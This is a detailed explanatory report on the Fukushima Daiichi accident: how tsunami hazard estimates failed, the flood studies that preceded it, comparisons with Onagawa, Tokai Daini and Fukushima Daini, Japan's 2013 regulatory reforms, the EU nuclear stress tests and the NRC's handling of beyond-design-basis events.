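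The first wave arrived about 40 minutes later, and the seawalls held it back. The second came about ten minutes after the first and covered the platform. It wrecked the seawater pumps, so the reactors lost their ultimate heat sink and most of the diesels lost their cooling water. Three of the plant's 13 diesels were cooled by air. The water did not appear to harm them, but it ruined the basement switchgear for two of them. Only one generator, at Unit 6, could still deliver power. Workers later connected it to Unit 5 as well, and both reactors reached a safe, cold state on 20 March.

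Units 1 to 5 were now in station blackout. The designers had counted on batteries to carry the plant through an eight-hour blackout. But the flood also reached the batteries or their connections in Units 1, 2 and 4, and battery power there failed within about 15 minutes. The control room of Units 1 and 2 went dark, and the operators could not read the water level in either reactor. They had no procedure for losing both alternating and direct current.

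Unit 1 had a cooling system that needed no pump. The operators had been switching it on and off, as their procedure required, to keep the reactor from cooling too quickly, and it was off when the power failed. According to *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs 2012), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, the fuel was being damaged within two or three hours of the tsunami, about when the operators recovered some instruments and had reason to suspect a problem. Steam-driven pumps kept Unit 3 cool for about 35 hours and Unit 2 for about 70. Fuel damage began seven or eight hours after the pumps stopped at each unit.

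Crews tried to inject water by other means, but they first had to lower the pressure in the reactors, and this took too long without power. They collected batteries from their cars to run instruments. Hydrogen from the overheated fuel exploded in the Unit 1 building and destroyed a cable and a hose that workers had just laid to Unit 2. Crews had a day or more in which outside power and pumps might have saved Units 2 and 3, but they had almost no time to save Unit 1.

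The IAEA concluded that the flood had disabled equipment at the first three levels of defence in depth at the same time and left operators without the means to carry out the fourth, accident management.

### Why the estimate stayed too low

Engineers in the 1960s commonly relied on historical records. They usually added a margin by taking the largest recorded earthquake in the region, increasing it, and assuming it would strike at the point closest to the site. The IAEA found that the earthquake assessment for Units 1 and 2 had mostly left out this step. TEPCO had no record of a large earthquake in the stretch of the Japan Trench off Fukushima, and it took this as evidence that none would occur. Earthquakes of about magnitude 9 had already struck elsewhere around the Pacific, in Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964.

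The Japan Society of Civil Engineers' 2002 method kept that assumption. Its standard model placed no tsunami-generating earthquake in the trench off Fukushima, so every later calculation with the method left out that source. In 2008, changing the assumed location of the earthquake raised the result by up to 4.5 metres. In 2009, TEPCO put better tide and seabed data into the method, and the result rose by 0.4 metres. The estimated severity was wrong because of the choice of earthquake sources, which more precise data could not correct.

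The government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, which coordinates official earthquake forecasts, had already questioned the choice in 2002, when it stated that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could occur anywhere along the trench from Sanriku to Boso. TEPCO later acknowledged that this stretch includes Fukushima. The headquarters estimated the chance for any particular part of the trench at about 6% in 30 years, or a return period of roughly 500 years. However, its 2005 hazard map gave a lower maximum magnitude of 7.7 to 8.0 off Fukushima and Miyagi.

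TEPCO did not work through the forecast until 2008, when a trial calculation gave a tsunami height of 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site. This was very close to the height reached there three years later, though partly by luck, since the real earthquake was much larger and of a different kind. TEPCO staff told the National Research Council that they had held back because there was no record of such an earthquake off Fukushima, neither the civil engineers nor government agencies assumed one there, and nobody had located the source of the 869 tsunami. In 2009 TEPCO and other operators asked the civil engineers to review the source models. They expected a new method in 2013.

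TEPCO reasonably chose to study the doubtful result, but it put no temporary protection in place during the study, and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), did not ask for any. The National Research Council called the lack of urgency puzzling, because TEPCO was acting quickly on earthquakes at the time. After the 2007 earthquake at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, TEPCO gave Fukushima Daiichi a fire-fighting system that could also inject water into the reactors, and an earthquake-resistant emergency centre, which opened in July 2010. Both helped after the tsunami flooded the plant in March 2011, because their use did not depend on the cause of the emergency.

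### The flood study of 2006 and the lesson of Blayais

Between January and July 2006, NISA and its technical support body ran a study group on flooding, which the power companies attended as observers. TEPCO's *Study Group on Flooding and actions taken in response* (2012) attributes the group to a US plant's weakness to internal flooding and to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which flooded seawater pumps at a plant in India. NISA officials also described the group as a response to the 2004 tsunami, according to The Japan Times' *NISA, Tepco knew in '06 of Fukushima tsunami threat* (2012). The Blayais flood may have been part of the background, but the available accounts do not link it to the group, and there is no good evidence that it was the cause.

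The group assumed that water would stand one metre above the ground indefinitely, and worked out what would fail. TEPCO's two-page summary *外部溢水勉強会検討結果について* (2 August 2006) gives the results for Fukushima Daiichi Unit 5. Water at 10 metres would disable the emergency seawater pumps but stay out of the buildings. Water at 14 metres would enter through the large equipment door of the turbine building and the entrance of the service building, spread through the turbine building, and could disable the power equipment. Units 1 to 4 stood 3 metres lower, so by the same reasoning water at around 11 metres could disable their power equipment.

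TEPCO correctly points out that the group did not consider whether such a tsunami was possible or likely, so the study is of limited use for judging risk. Leaving that question aside also made the study useful, because the group could find a cliff-edge effect without settling any argument about earthquakes. Sealed doors and higher switchgear would have helped against water from any source, and TEPCO could have started on them in 2006.

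NISA warned the companies orally that a tsunami above the calculated height could disable the seawater pumps and damage reactor cores. It said that plants with little margin should consider specific measures and that the message should go to top management. TEPCO says that the request reached the head of its nuclear division, that the company was studying better waterproofing for the pump motors, and that NISA had not mentioned flooded buildings. NISA set no deadline and did not follow up, so its oral request was a weak response to possible core damage.

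TEPCO had also looked at the Blayais flood. In the exchange printed in the Carnegie Endowment's *A Discussion With TEPCO About Carnegie's Fukushima Paper* (2012), the company said it had received the details through the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an industry body. It noted that the French designers had left out wave height, correctly found that its own design included waves, and decided to change nothing. Acton and Hibbs replied that the more important lesson was to keep a wide margin above the design flood, because of cliff-edge effects.

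### Plants that stood higher or had better defences

The same tsunami struck other plants on the coast. The figures below come mostly from the National Research Council, and heights are in metres.

| Plant | Tsunami at the shore | Main platform | Grid power after the earthquake | Diesels after the tsunami |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onagawa | 13 | 14.8 | One line of five | Three of five running |
| Fukushima Daiichi | 13 | 10 and 13 | None | One of 13 usable |
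| Fukushima Daini | 9 | 12 | One line | Most lost |
| Tokai Daini | 5.4 | 8 | None | Two of three running |

Onagawa was the nuclear plant closest to the earthquake and met a tsunami about as high as the one at Fukushima Daiichi. All three of its reactors reached cold shutdown safely within half a day. Acton and Hibbs report that a civil engineer at the owner, Tohoku Electric Power, knew the local history of tsunamis and had insisted on a higher site further from the sea. But the platform was only 1.8 metres above the wave, and the coast nearby sank by more than a metre during the earthquake. Water also entered one basement, flooding cooling pumps and disabling two diesel generators. Onagawa is good evidence for choosing a site conservatively, but weaker evidence that its designers had a method that would have coped with a slightly larger wave.

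A modest upgrade helped Tokai Daini, 160 kilometres south of Fukushima, withstand the tsunami. After the local prefecture published new tsunami estimates in 2007, the plant's owner, the Japan Atomic Power Company, raised the wall around its seawater pumps to 6.1 metres and started sealing the pump pits. When the 5.4-metre tsunami arrived, workers had sealed the pipe openings in one pit but not in the other. The unsealed pit flooded, and the plant lost one of its three emergency diesel generators. The other two kept running because the sealed pit stayed dry, and they supplied power during the two days the site was without the grid. Acton and Hibbs judge that the plant would almost certainly have lost all three generators without the upgrade.

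TEPCO also underestimated the tsunami at Fukushima Daini, its other plant, 12 kilometres south of Fukushima Daiichi. It had estimated a height of 5.2 metres, but the tsunami reached 9. Water disabled most of the diesels and seawater pumps, but one grid line and the batteries survived, so operators could still monitor the reactors. Staff replaced motors and laid nearly 9 kilometres of temporary cable, and all four reactors were in cold shutdown by 15 March. The plant survived a beyond-design-basis flood largely because it still had some power, which was not due to any flood defence.

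### Was the accident foreseeable?

Acton and Hibbs argue that the accident was preventable. Researchers had found layers of sediment from huge tsunamis that struck the region about once every 1,000 years, the last of them in 869. One catalogue listed 12 tsunamis higher than 10 metres in and around Japan since 1498. NISA had neither commissioned nor reviewed any calculation of tsunami run-up at the plant. The remedies were ordinary: higher or watertight rooms for generators and batteries, protected pumps, and a second way to remove heat. Acton and Hibbs say only that better practice "might" have revealed the danger, and they accept that warning signs are easier to see afterwards.

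In its replies to the Carnegie Endowment, TEPCO pointed out that it had used the accepted Japanese method for assessing tsunamis, which also appeared in an annex to an IAEA guide. It also said that nobody could have known the return period of such a tsunami before 2011. Acton and Hibbs answered that inclusion in an annex did not mean the IAEA had endorsed the method, and that the method ignored debris and the force of the water. They also objected that TEPCO had effectively demanded proof of the danger before it would make changes.

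That objection is persuasive, and rough numbers support it. Suppose TEPCO had given the 2002 forecast only a 10% chance of being right. The forecast was for a 500-year earthquake, and the trial calculation indicated that it would flood the platform. The estimated frequency of such a flood would still have been about once in 5,000 years. That is twice the target frequency that French experts later chose for any single flood situation, and at Fukushima such a flood could disable several reactors at once.

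A stronger counterargument is that acting on the forecast might not have been enough. The real earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0, and its tsunami was higher at the shore than forecast. Japan's Supreme Court relied on this point in June 2022 when it ruled, three to one, that the state did not owe damages to evacuees. The majority reasoned that the government would probably have ordered a seawall designed for the predicted tsunami, and that the real tsunami would have flooded the site anyway. The dissenting judge thought waterproofing was also a realistic measure. The National Research Council took a middle position, concluding that extra protection might not have kept the plant safe but could have reduced the damage and given operators more time.

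Other courts have disagreed about whether TEPCO's managers were responsible. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, and held that waterproofing could have prevented the disaster. The Tokyo High Court reversed this in June 2025 because it did not think the forecast was reliable enough to require immediate action. In the criminal case, the Tokyo District Court acquitted three former executives in 2019, and the Supreme Court ended the case in March 2025 without a conviction.

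These judgments concern the liability of particular people and of the state, which requires a higher standard than good engineering does. The Japanese parliament's 2012 inquiry looked at the institutions. It called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, as quoted in beSpacific's *Report*. By 2006, water above the platform was a known possibility with known consequences, and that was enough to justify cheap protection, even though probably nobody could have predicted the 2011 earthquake.

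### What Japan changed in 2013

The first response was almost purely an event-specific revision. Within weeks NISA ordered seawalls at least 15 metres high at coastal plants, and Chubu Electric Power began an 18-metre wall at its Hamaoka plant. Japanese experts told Acton and Hibbs that political pressure had produced these heights, without any site-specific tsunami calculation. Chubu later raised its wall to 22 metres, but its own hazard calculation eventually gave a design tsunami of 25.2 metres.

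The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced NISA as regulator in September 2012. Its rules, which took effect in July 2013, are much broader than the seawall order.

Before the accident, Japan did not require plants to reassess their hazards systematically, and its guidance on tsunamis was a brief, loosely worded clause. The most general change is that the amended law requires licensed plants to meet current standards, even those newer than their licences. The NRA can order a plant to stop operating if it does not comply. This compulsory backfit allows new knowledge to be applied to old plants.

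Each operator must also set a design tsunami for its own site that accounts for undersea landslides as well as earthquakes, and must use walls and watertight doors to keep the water away from safety equipment. For earthquakes, operators must treat a fault as active if they cannot rule out movement in the last 120,000 to 130,000 years, and must look back 400,000 years where the evidence is unclear. They may not place important safety buildings over the surface trace of an active fault.

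The rules also require operators to assess several hazards that had little to do with the 2011 disaster: tornadoes, forest fires, volcanoes within 160 kilometres, and flooding from inside the plant. Chugoku Electric Power's *島根原子力発電所２号炉 溢水による損傷の防止等* (2020), a filing on internal flooding at Shimane Unit 2, covers burst pipes, water from fire-fighting, leaks after an earthquake, spray and steam, and water slopping out of the fuel pool.

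The rules also make severe-accident measures compulsory. Earlier guidance covered only a "short-term" loss of alternating-current power. One Japanese executive told Acton and Hibbs that the industry took this to mean 30 minutes or less. Operators now need mobile generators and pumps, additional ways to inject water and remove heat, and ways to protect the containment. They must also build a separate backup facility, with its own control room, that could keep the reactor under control after a deliberate aircraft crash. Unlike the seawalls, these measures are general revisions.

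### The rules in use up to 2026

By early 2026, 15 reactors had restarted under the new rules. Onagawa Unit 2 restarted in 2024. Its design tsunami is now 23.1 metres, and it has a 29-metre wall, although the plant had stayed above the 2011 tsunami without a wall. TEPCO restarted its first reactor since the accident, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Unit 6, in January 2026.

The NRA has shown that it will enforce a deadline. Kyushu Electric Power had to shut down Sendai Unit 1 in March 2020 because its backup facility against deliberate attack was late. But operators have five years from the approval of their detailed construction plans to build that facility, so a reactor can run for some time without it.

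The NRA has also used its backfit power for hazards other than the one that struck Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. In 2019 it ordered Kansai Electric Power to recalculate how much ash its three plants might receive from Mount Daisen, after new evidence of a larger past eruption. The assumed depth rose from 10 centimetres to more than 20. The NRA let the reactors run in the meantime because it did not consider an eruption imminent. It also drew on an event abroad, as TEPCO had not done with the Blayais flood. In 2018 a tsunami in Indonesia followed a volcanic collapse and arrived without an official warning, and Kansai Electric had to show that its Takahama plant could close its intake gates in time if the same happened there.

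In November 2024 the NRA refused to approve a reactor for the first time. The reactor was Tsuruga Unit 2, owned by the Japan Atomic Power Company, which also owns Tokai Daini. The NRA concluded that a fault near the reactor building might be active and might continue beneath it. Under the rules, the NRA could refuse approval because the company had not proved otherwise. This reverses the standard of proof that TEPCO had applied to its 2008 trial calculation. The decision came nine years after the company applied. During that time the NRA suspended the review after finding that the company had rewritten descriptions of rock samples.

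A similar data problem emerged at Hamaoka in January 2026. Chubu Electric had told the NRA that it would simulate sets of 20 ground motions and use the one closest to the average. It then disclosed that staff might have chosen the motion they wanted and picked the other 19 to make it look average. If simulated motions typically vary by 20% around their mean, a motion at the low end of that range would understate the design earthquake by a fifth, and a reviewer who saw only the final 20 would find no error in the arithmetic. The NRA called the conduct fabrication and halted its review of the plant. It had broadly accepted the ground motion in 2023 and began to look into the selection only after an outside tip.

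## The European stress tests and the search for safety margins

European governments responded before Japan rewrote its rules. On 25 March 2011, two weeks after the tsunami, the EU's heads of state and government asked for a safety review of every nuclear plant in the Union. The European Commission organised the reviews with the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG), a group of national regulators. Within two months they agreed on a specification for the reviews, which they called "stress tests".

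An ordinary safety review checks that a plant can withstand its design basis. In the stress tests, operators also had to work out how far conditions could exceed the design basis before the plant reached a cliff edge, and what would happen then.

### What operators had to work out

The first of three topics in ENSREG's *Peer review report* (2012) was natural hazards, meaning earthquakes, floods and extreme weather. For floods, ENSREG told operators to start at the design-basis level, assume progressively higher water, note where safety functions failed, and look for improvements. Operators did not need to know how likely each level was.

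The second topic was the loss of power and cooling. Operators assumed that a plant had lost the grid, then its emergency generators too, then its ultimate heat sink, and then the generators and the heat sink together. They had to consider these losses "regardless of their cause or frequency". The main result was a coping time, the number of hours before the fuel overheats if staff do nothing.

The third topic was severe accident management, the procedures and equipment for limiting an accident once fuel is at risk of melting. The equipment includes devices that remove hydrogen before it can explode and filtered vents that lower the pressure in the containment.

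An example with invented numbers shows how the first two topics are connected. Suppose a plant's design flood is 6.0 metres and water enters the generator building at 6.3 metres, which leaves a flood margin of 0.3 metres. If the water disables the generators and the grid has already failed, the fuel overheats after three hours. The operator can raise the door sills to 7 metres or keep a pump on high ground that staff can connect within three hours. Higher sills help only against water, while the pump also helps if a fire destroys the generators.

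### Seventeen countries and 165 reactors

Operators had from June to the end of October 2011 to assess their own plants. National regulators checked the results and published national reports by the end of December. Between January and April 2012, more than 70 reviewers from 24 countries examined those reports. They sent over 2,000 written questions and spent two weeks in Luxembourg hearing from each country's regulators. Teams of eight then spent three or four days in each country and visited one plant there. Nobody reviewed their own country. ASN (2012) estimated that the whole exercise took 500 person-years.

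Fifteen EU countries, Switzerland and Ukraine took part in the stress tests. Published reactor counts differ mainly because they cover different groups of reactors. The European Commission's 2012 report to governments, *Comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants*, lists 132 operating reactors and 13 closed ones in the EU, 15 in Ukraine and 5 in Switzerland, for a total of 145 in the EU and 165 overall.

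ENSREG's "over 140" refers to reactors in the EU countries. An announcement carried by EUbusiness (2011) gave 143, which probably leaves out two reactors in Lithuania that had closed before the tests began. World Nuclear News' *Stress tests on the home straight* gives 147 for all 17 countries, which is too low for that group. It equals the 132 operating EU reactors plus Ukraine's 15, perhaps by coincidence.

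### How long the fuel stays cool without power

All 17 countries completed the second topic, and ENSREG judged most of the work good. The times below are for a station blackout in which staff take no action. For reactors, they run until the fuel exceeds its safe temperature limit, when damage to the fuel tubes may begin. For the storage pool, they run until the water no longer covers the fuel.

| Situation | Time available |
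|---|---|
| Some boiling water reactors at power | 30–40 minutes |
| Large pressurised water reactor at power | 1–4 hours |
| Pressurised water reactor open for refuelling, a few days after shutdown | 1–3 hours |
| Small pressurised water reactor at power | About 10 hours |
| British advanced gas-cooled reactor | More than 10 hours |
| Storage pool holding an entire reactor core | 7–9 hours |

The differences come largely from how much water or other material can absorb the heat. In a pressurised water reactor, the heat first boils a separate stock of water in the steam generators, whereas in a boiling water reactor it boils the water around the fuel itself. If a boiling water reactor was producing 2,500 megawatts of heat before shutdown, its decay heat averages roughly 50 megawatts over the next 40 minutes, enough to boil away around 80 tonnes of water at the pressure inside the reactor.

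Many boiling water reactors have a steam-driven pump that replaces this water without alternating current, like the pumps that kept Units 2 and 3 at Fukushima Daiichi cool for a day or more. The European Commission staff paper *Technical summary on the implementation of comprehensive risk and safety assessments* (2012) identifies four reactors whose core cooling relied on electric pumps: Olkiluoto 1 and 2 in Finland and Forsmark 1 and 2 in Sweden. If all their backup power failed, plant staff would have little more than half an hour to restore cooling. The paper recommends that every plant have enough time to do this, with a margin, and advises against relying on organisational measures alone.

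Countermeasures make these times much longer. Diesel-driven pumps that feed the steam generators can keep the fuel cool for more than 72 hours, and some plants could continue for 8 to 10 days with pumps from the fire-fighting system. Losing the heat sink alone did not produce a cliff edge at any plant, because plants had other ways of removing heat for at least three days as long as they had power.

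ENSREG did not ask operators to extend their analyses beyond 72 hours. At Fukushima Daiichi Unit 2, fuel damage began about 77 hours after the earthquake, so an analysis that ended at 72 hours would not have covered it.

Tracing the effects of a power loss through the whole plant also exposed practical problems that a flood analysis might have missed. Electrically locked turnstiles could keep staff from reaching valves they needed to turn by hand. Some valves close when power fails, which is normally the safe position, but in a blackout they would block the flow of cooling water. Some plants had plenty of diesel fuel on site but needed electricity to move it to the generators. Some sites with several reactors had too little equipment and staff to handle an emergency at all of them.

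Batteries, which power instruments, controls and emergency lighting, were another limit. Most were designed to last one to three hours, although in tests at some plants they lasted six to nine. A steam-driven pump may keep running after the batteries run out, but operators will have difficulty controlling it if they cannot read the water level.

### Floods at Tihange and the missing margins

Operators did much worse on the first topic. Most countries could show that their design-basis floods and earthquakes rested on a sound method, but only a few analysed the effects of progressively higher water levels, as ENSREG had asked. For earthquakes, nearly half the countries used neither of the two established methods for calculating margins and said only that their plants had margins. The assessments of extreme weather were weaker still. In Belgium, for example, the design values for weather came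 mainly from historical data and corresponded to a return period of around 100 years.

In 2011 the design of Tihange, a Belgian plant with three large pressurised water reactors on the river Meuse, protected it against river floods with a return period of up to 400 years. The chance of a flood exceeding that design basis in 40 years is $1 - (1 - 1/400)^{40}$, or 9.5%. Belgium planned to adopt a 10,000-year flood as the new design basis, which would reduce the chance to 0.4%. The peer reviewers called the plant's existing margins for a flood of that size relatively low and urged the regulator to ensure that all the planned works were carried out.

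If a flood above the design level cut off grid power and disabled every generator at a large pressurised water reactor, staff would typically have one to four hours before the fuel overheated. Tihange's further defences included a second set of safety systems in bunkers, steam-driven pumps, and mobile pumps with connection points already in place. Whether these would work depends on which parts of the site the water reaches.

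At Tihange 1, the earthquake-proof tanks for the second set of diesel generators held enough fuel for only 7.5 hours. If an earthquake disabled the grid and the first set of generators, and crews could not refuel the second set, the reactor fuel might start to overheat roughly 9 to 12 hours after the shock, or somewhat later because decay heat would have fallen by then. The reviewers asked the Belgian regulator to consider a larger protected tank, which would be a cheap way to gain time.

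Many countries skipped the flood calculation because they considered a flood above the design basis extremely unlikely. ENSREG accepted this where local geography made such a flood practically impossible, and otherwise recommended doing the calculation. That seems right, because even if all 58 operating sites in the EU were designed for a true 10,000-year flood level and floods at different sites were independent, the chance that at least one site would see a larger flood in 40 years is $1 - 0.9999^{2320}$, or 21%. The flood frequencies are also uncertain, as TEPCO's estimates had just shown.

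ENSREG thought the short timetable and the lack of an agreed method might explain the gaps. Operators who raised the assumed water level found useful and affordable improvements. Some countries that had skipped the calculation also identified changes, such as higher openings into protected rooms and temporary flood barriers. ENSREG also advised regulators not to exclude a scenario from accident planning just because its calculated risk was low, especially if its consequences would be very serious.

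### What the Commission counted

In October 2012 the Commission reported that national regulators had found no technical reason to close any plant, but that nearly all plants needed improvements. In many cases, plants had still not put in place measures that governments had agreed on after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

EUbusiness' *Nuclear stress tests* (2012), which reprints the Commission's questions and answers, gives the number of EU reactors with each shortfall.

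| Shortfall | Reactors out of 145 |
|---|---|
| Emergency equipment not stored where it would survive general devastation | 81 |
| Severe accident guidelines missing or incomplete | 79 |
| Design earthquake below the international minimum | 65 |
| Flood hazard not calculated for 10,000 years | 62 |
| Earthquake hazard not calculated for 10,000 years | 54 |
| No passive protection against hydrogen explosions | 40 |
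| No filtered vent for the containment | 32 |
| No backup emergency control room | 24 |
| Less than an hour to act in a blackout | 5 |

The Commission used a 10,000-year return period as the common minimum for floods and earthquakes. The minimum design earthquake produces a ground acceleration of one-tenth that of gravity, whatever the local hazard.

The flood figure of 62 matches the number of reactors in the staff paper's only three exceptions to the 10,000-year standard: 58 in France, three at Tihange and one at Borssele in the Netherlands. It does not mean that 62 reactors were poorly protected. The earthquake figure has a similar origin. France used probabilistic earthquake assessment at only three plants with two reactors each, which leaves 52 reactors without it, and Romania's two reactors had a 1,000-year design earthquake.

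So most of both totals reflects the French practice of setting the hazard without a 10,000-year calculation. For floods, the French method adds margins to a 1,000-year level. This could give more or less protection than a calculated 10,000-year level, and the count doesn't show which. Comparing the method with those used in other countries, as the peer reviewers recommended, would be more informative.

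Some of the other totals are also uncertain. The staff paper names Germany, Lithuania and the Netherlands as the exceptions to the minimum design earthquake, but those countries had only 20 of the 65 reactors counted. The Commission's main report puts the number of reactors with less than an hour to act at four, not five. AFP's *Nuclear safety upgrade needed 'nearly everywhere' in Europe* (2012) reports that ten British plants lacked devices to protect against hydrogen. However, nearly all British reactors were gas-cooled, and according to the staff paper, hydrogen is not a sensitive issue for gas-cooled reactors.

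The count for equipment storage probably matters most in practice, since mobile pumps and generators help only if they survive the disaster. For example, the reviewers wanted better protection for the mobile generators at Bulgaria's Kozloduy plant against earthquakes above the design basis, and stronger buildings for the fire brigades in the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

The Commission estimated that improvements would cost €30 million to €200 million per reactor, and €10 billion to €25 billion in total. At €30 million each, improving all 132 reactors would cost only about €4 billion, so the Commission evidently expected most of them to need more than the minimum.

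ASN objected that the Commission had not involved the regulators in preparing these conclusions or told them its method. It also complained that the Commission had ignored accidents at several reactors on one site and the need for rapid outside help. This second complaint is only partly fair, because the staff paper discusses both subjects, although the Commission's checklist of main recommendations omits them.

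### Objections to the tests

ENSREG gave the stress tests no pass mark below which a plant had to close, and the Commission had no legal power to close one. There was no agreed figure for an adequate flood or earthquake margin, so any pass mark for those would have been somewhat arbitrary. A minimum coping time would have been easier to set, and after the results came in, the Commission recommended one of more than an hour. A requirement to report flood margins in metres of water might have helped more than a pass mark, since many countries avoided calculating them.

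The reliance on documents was a more serious weakness. Operators assessed themselves, regulators reviewed those assessments, and the peer reviewers mostly read the regulators' reports. Two thousand questions amount to about 12 per reactor. ENSREG acknowledged that the process could neither verify everything nor replace national inspections. Apart from minor deviations, it found no sign that any plant was failing to comply with its licence. But French inspectors had found badly managed watertight areas at several sites in the same year, and a visiting team might easily miss such a fault.

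The first visits covered sites with 43 reactors. After criticism, reviewers went to eight more sites in September 2012, partly to address concerns about plants near borders. By the end they had visited sites with 54 of the EU's 145 reactors, including every operating reactor type. That is a reasonable sample for checking whether the national reports were credible, but only a local inspector is likely to find a missing seal at a particular plant.

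In May 2011 the Commission stated that the stress tests would cover the effects of aircraft crashes and terrorist attacks. Governments then assigned security issues to a separate group, which discussed physical protection, deliberate aircraft crashes, cyber-attacks, emergency planning and exercises, but did not assess individual plants. Greenpeace (2012) complained that the group worked in private with no outside scrutiny.

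The Commission replied that security was a national responsibility and that the subject required confidentiality. The need for confidentiality does not explain why the group did not look at individual plants in private, though it is a good reason not to publish a plant's weaknesses.

ENSREG and the Commission argued in *Stress tests and Peer Review Process* (2012) that the work on lost safety systems also gave useful information about aircraft crashes. The argument holds for a crash that causes a blackout by destroying the grid connection and the generators, because the same coping times apply. But a crash may also start a large fuel fire, break open a storage pool or kill the staff who would connect the mobile pumps, and the blackout analysis includes none of these. The Commission conceded that neither the safety tests nor the security report had answered all the relevant questions about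 crashes. Belgium, Germany, Slovenia and the Netherlands included aircraft crashes in their national assessments.

The tests also largely assessed the plants as designed and left ageing equipment to later reviews. In the summer of 2012, inspectors at the Belgian reactor Doel 3 found many flaws in the reactor vessel's steel. The stress tests were not designed to find such defects. The Commission cited Doel 3 as a reason for continual checks and recommended that regulators include ageing in future safety reviews.

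The stress tests also left out emergency planning outside the plants, although 111 EU reactors had more than 100,000 people living within 30 kilometres. The Commission therefore ordered a separate study.

Austria abstained when ENSREG approved the peer review report in April 2012. The country has no nuclear power and has long opposed it, but an Austrian official had sat on the eight-member board that ran the review. Although the abstention suggests that agreement was incomplete, without a stated technical objection it is weak evidence about the quality of the review.

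### Where the starting hazards narrowed the search

The second topic, loss of power or cooling, came close to a revision that covers every cause of an accident. Renneberg (2011), in *The European "Stress test" for Nuclear Power Plants*, a study for the Greens in the European Parliament, warned that an accident in Europe might combine a fire, a human error, leaking pipes and a clogged cooling circuit, and that no one can assess all such combinations in advance. An analysis that starts from lost power or lost cooling doesn't have to list them. If a fire and a human error together cause a blackout, the plant has the same number of hours before fuel damage as in any other blackout.

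However, ENSREG's specification left out further failures on top of the blackout and the lost heat sink. It would therefore not cover Renneberg's leaking pipe, although a leak can greatly shorten the time available. The analysis was also limited to power and the heat sink. An attack on a plant's control systems might leave both working while operators could not trust their instruments, and the tests include no coping time for that situation.

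The first topic was much closer to an event-specific revision. ENSREG chose the hazards in light of Fukushima, and operators mostly considered more severe versions of them without looking for new ones. Europe had no equivalent of the French search for flood hazards after Blayais. The tests paid particularly little attention to combinations of weather hazards, and countries were inconsistent in how they treated fires and floods that an earthquake might cause.

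The uneven results suggest that general questions can be easier to answer than specific ones. Every country worked out what a blackout would do because none could dismiss one as too unlikely to consider, whereas many dismissed floods for that reason.

### Action plans, the 2014 directive and later reviews

ENSREG adopted a European action plan in July 2012, and national regulators published their own plans around the end of the year. According to NS Energy, a peer review of the national plans was due at a workshop in April 2013. The Commission wanted the vast majority of the improvements finished by 2015.

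The European Commission also wanted to revise the EU's 2009 nuclear safety directive, which contained mainly general principles about who was responsible for safety. The directive gave regulators no common way to agree on technical standards and set only minimal rules on their independence. Twelve member states missed the July 2011 deadline for writing it into national law.

EU governments adopted an amendment, Directive 2014/87/Euratom, in July 2014. It sets an objective of preventing accidents and, if one happens, avoiding large radioactive releases and releases that occur too early for people nearby to be protected. The objective applies in full to plants first licensed for construction after August 2014. For older plants, it serves as a reference for reasonably practicable improvements. Operators must reassess safety at least every ten years, and the directive calls for defence in depth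 against extreme natural hazards and unintended man-made ones.

These revisions are mostly general and leave a lot to national judgement. The directive sets no return period, flood margin or minimum coping time, and the phrase "reasonably practicable" allows regulators to reach different conclusions about the same old reactor. The word "unintended" also excludes deliberate attacks from the directive's scope.

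The requirement for topical peer reviews may be the most useful change for finding unforeseen problems. At least every six years, member states must choose a technical subject, assess their own plants and let other countries examine the results. The first review, begun in 2017, covered the management of ageing, which the stress tests had left out. The second, begun in 2023, covered fire protection. Neither was a response to another accident like Fukushima. But each review covers only one subject, so a weakness in another area could go unreviewed for many years.

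The improvements from 2012 have taken much longer than the Commission intended. ENSREG still monitors the national action plans through status reports, usually every two years. The latest report it lists is from 2023, eight years after the Commission's target. In France, EDF was still installing parts of its hardened core in 2026.

Security remains outside ENSREG's remit. In May 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the campaign groups European Environmental Bureau and Nuclear Transparency Watch asked for a new round of tests that would include acts of war (*The need for a stress test on safety related issues*, 2022).

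## The US task force and its proposal for a single category of rare events

Before the Fukushima accident, US plants had to prepare for several kinds of event outside their design basis. The NRC had added these requirements one at a time since the 1970s, usually after an accident, an attack or a worrying study. In July 2011 a task force of senior NRC staff proposed gathering them into one category with common standards. The commissioners who head the agency rejected the proposal. In 2026 the NRC proposed a separate legal category for such events, this time largely to limit what designers of new reactors must analyse.

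### Four decades of additions

The idea of design-basis events dates from the 1960s, when the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, drew up a set of disturbances and accidents that safety systems had to handle. In the early 1970s its staff began to ask what would happen if an ordinary disturbance called for a shutdown and the control rods failed to go in. The reactor would then keep producing far more heat than decay heat alone. The question was still open in 1983, when the automatic shutdown failed twice in four days at the Salem plant in New Jersey and operators shut the reactor down by hand. The NRC adopted a rule on the subject the next year.

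The NRC handled station blackout similarly, with a rule from the 1980s that requires each plant to cope with a blackout for a set time. Miller and colleagues point out that the NRC left the official list of design-basis events unchanged in both cases. Blackout equipment does not have to meet the strict quality assurance rules for design-basis safety equipment.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to about 120 new actions per plant. An inquiry for the NRC had recommended the more basic step of widening the set of design-basis accidents and deciding whether some plants needed built-in features to limit a core melt. The commissioners followed that advice only in part. They encouraged operators to search for weaknesses with PRA and to write guidelines for managing a severe accident, but did not require existing plants to do either. Designers of new reactors later had to do a PRA and explain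 how their design would limit a severe accident.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered each plant to plan how it would keep the reactor and the fuel pool cool after losing a large area to fire or explosion. The NRC later turned the orders into a regulation. In 2009 it added a rule requiring designers of new reactors to assess a deliberate crash by a large airliner and show how the design would limit the damage with little help from operators.

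The legal status of such measures affects whether the NRC can impose them. US law requires adequate protection of the public at every plant, regardless of cost. The NRC can impose new requirements on an already licensed plant, called backfits, to reach that level. To go further, it normally has to show that a backfit would improve safety substantially and that the benefit justifies the cost. Miller and colleagues found that regulators often equated the design basis with adequate protection and treated most measures beyond it as optional improvements. The measures for fires and explosions introduced after the 2001 attacks were an exception, because the commissioners decided that the attacks had changed what counted as adequate protection.

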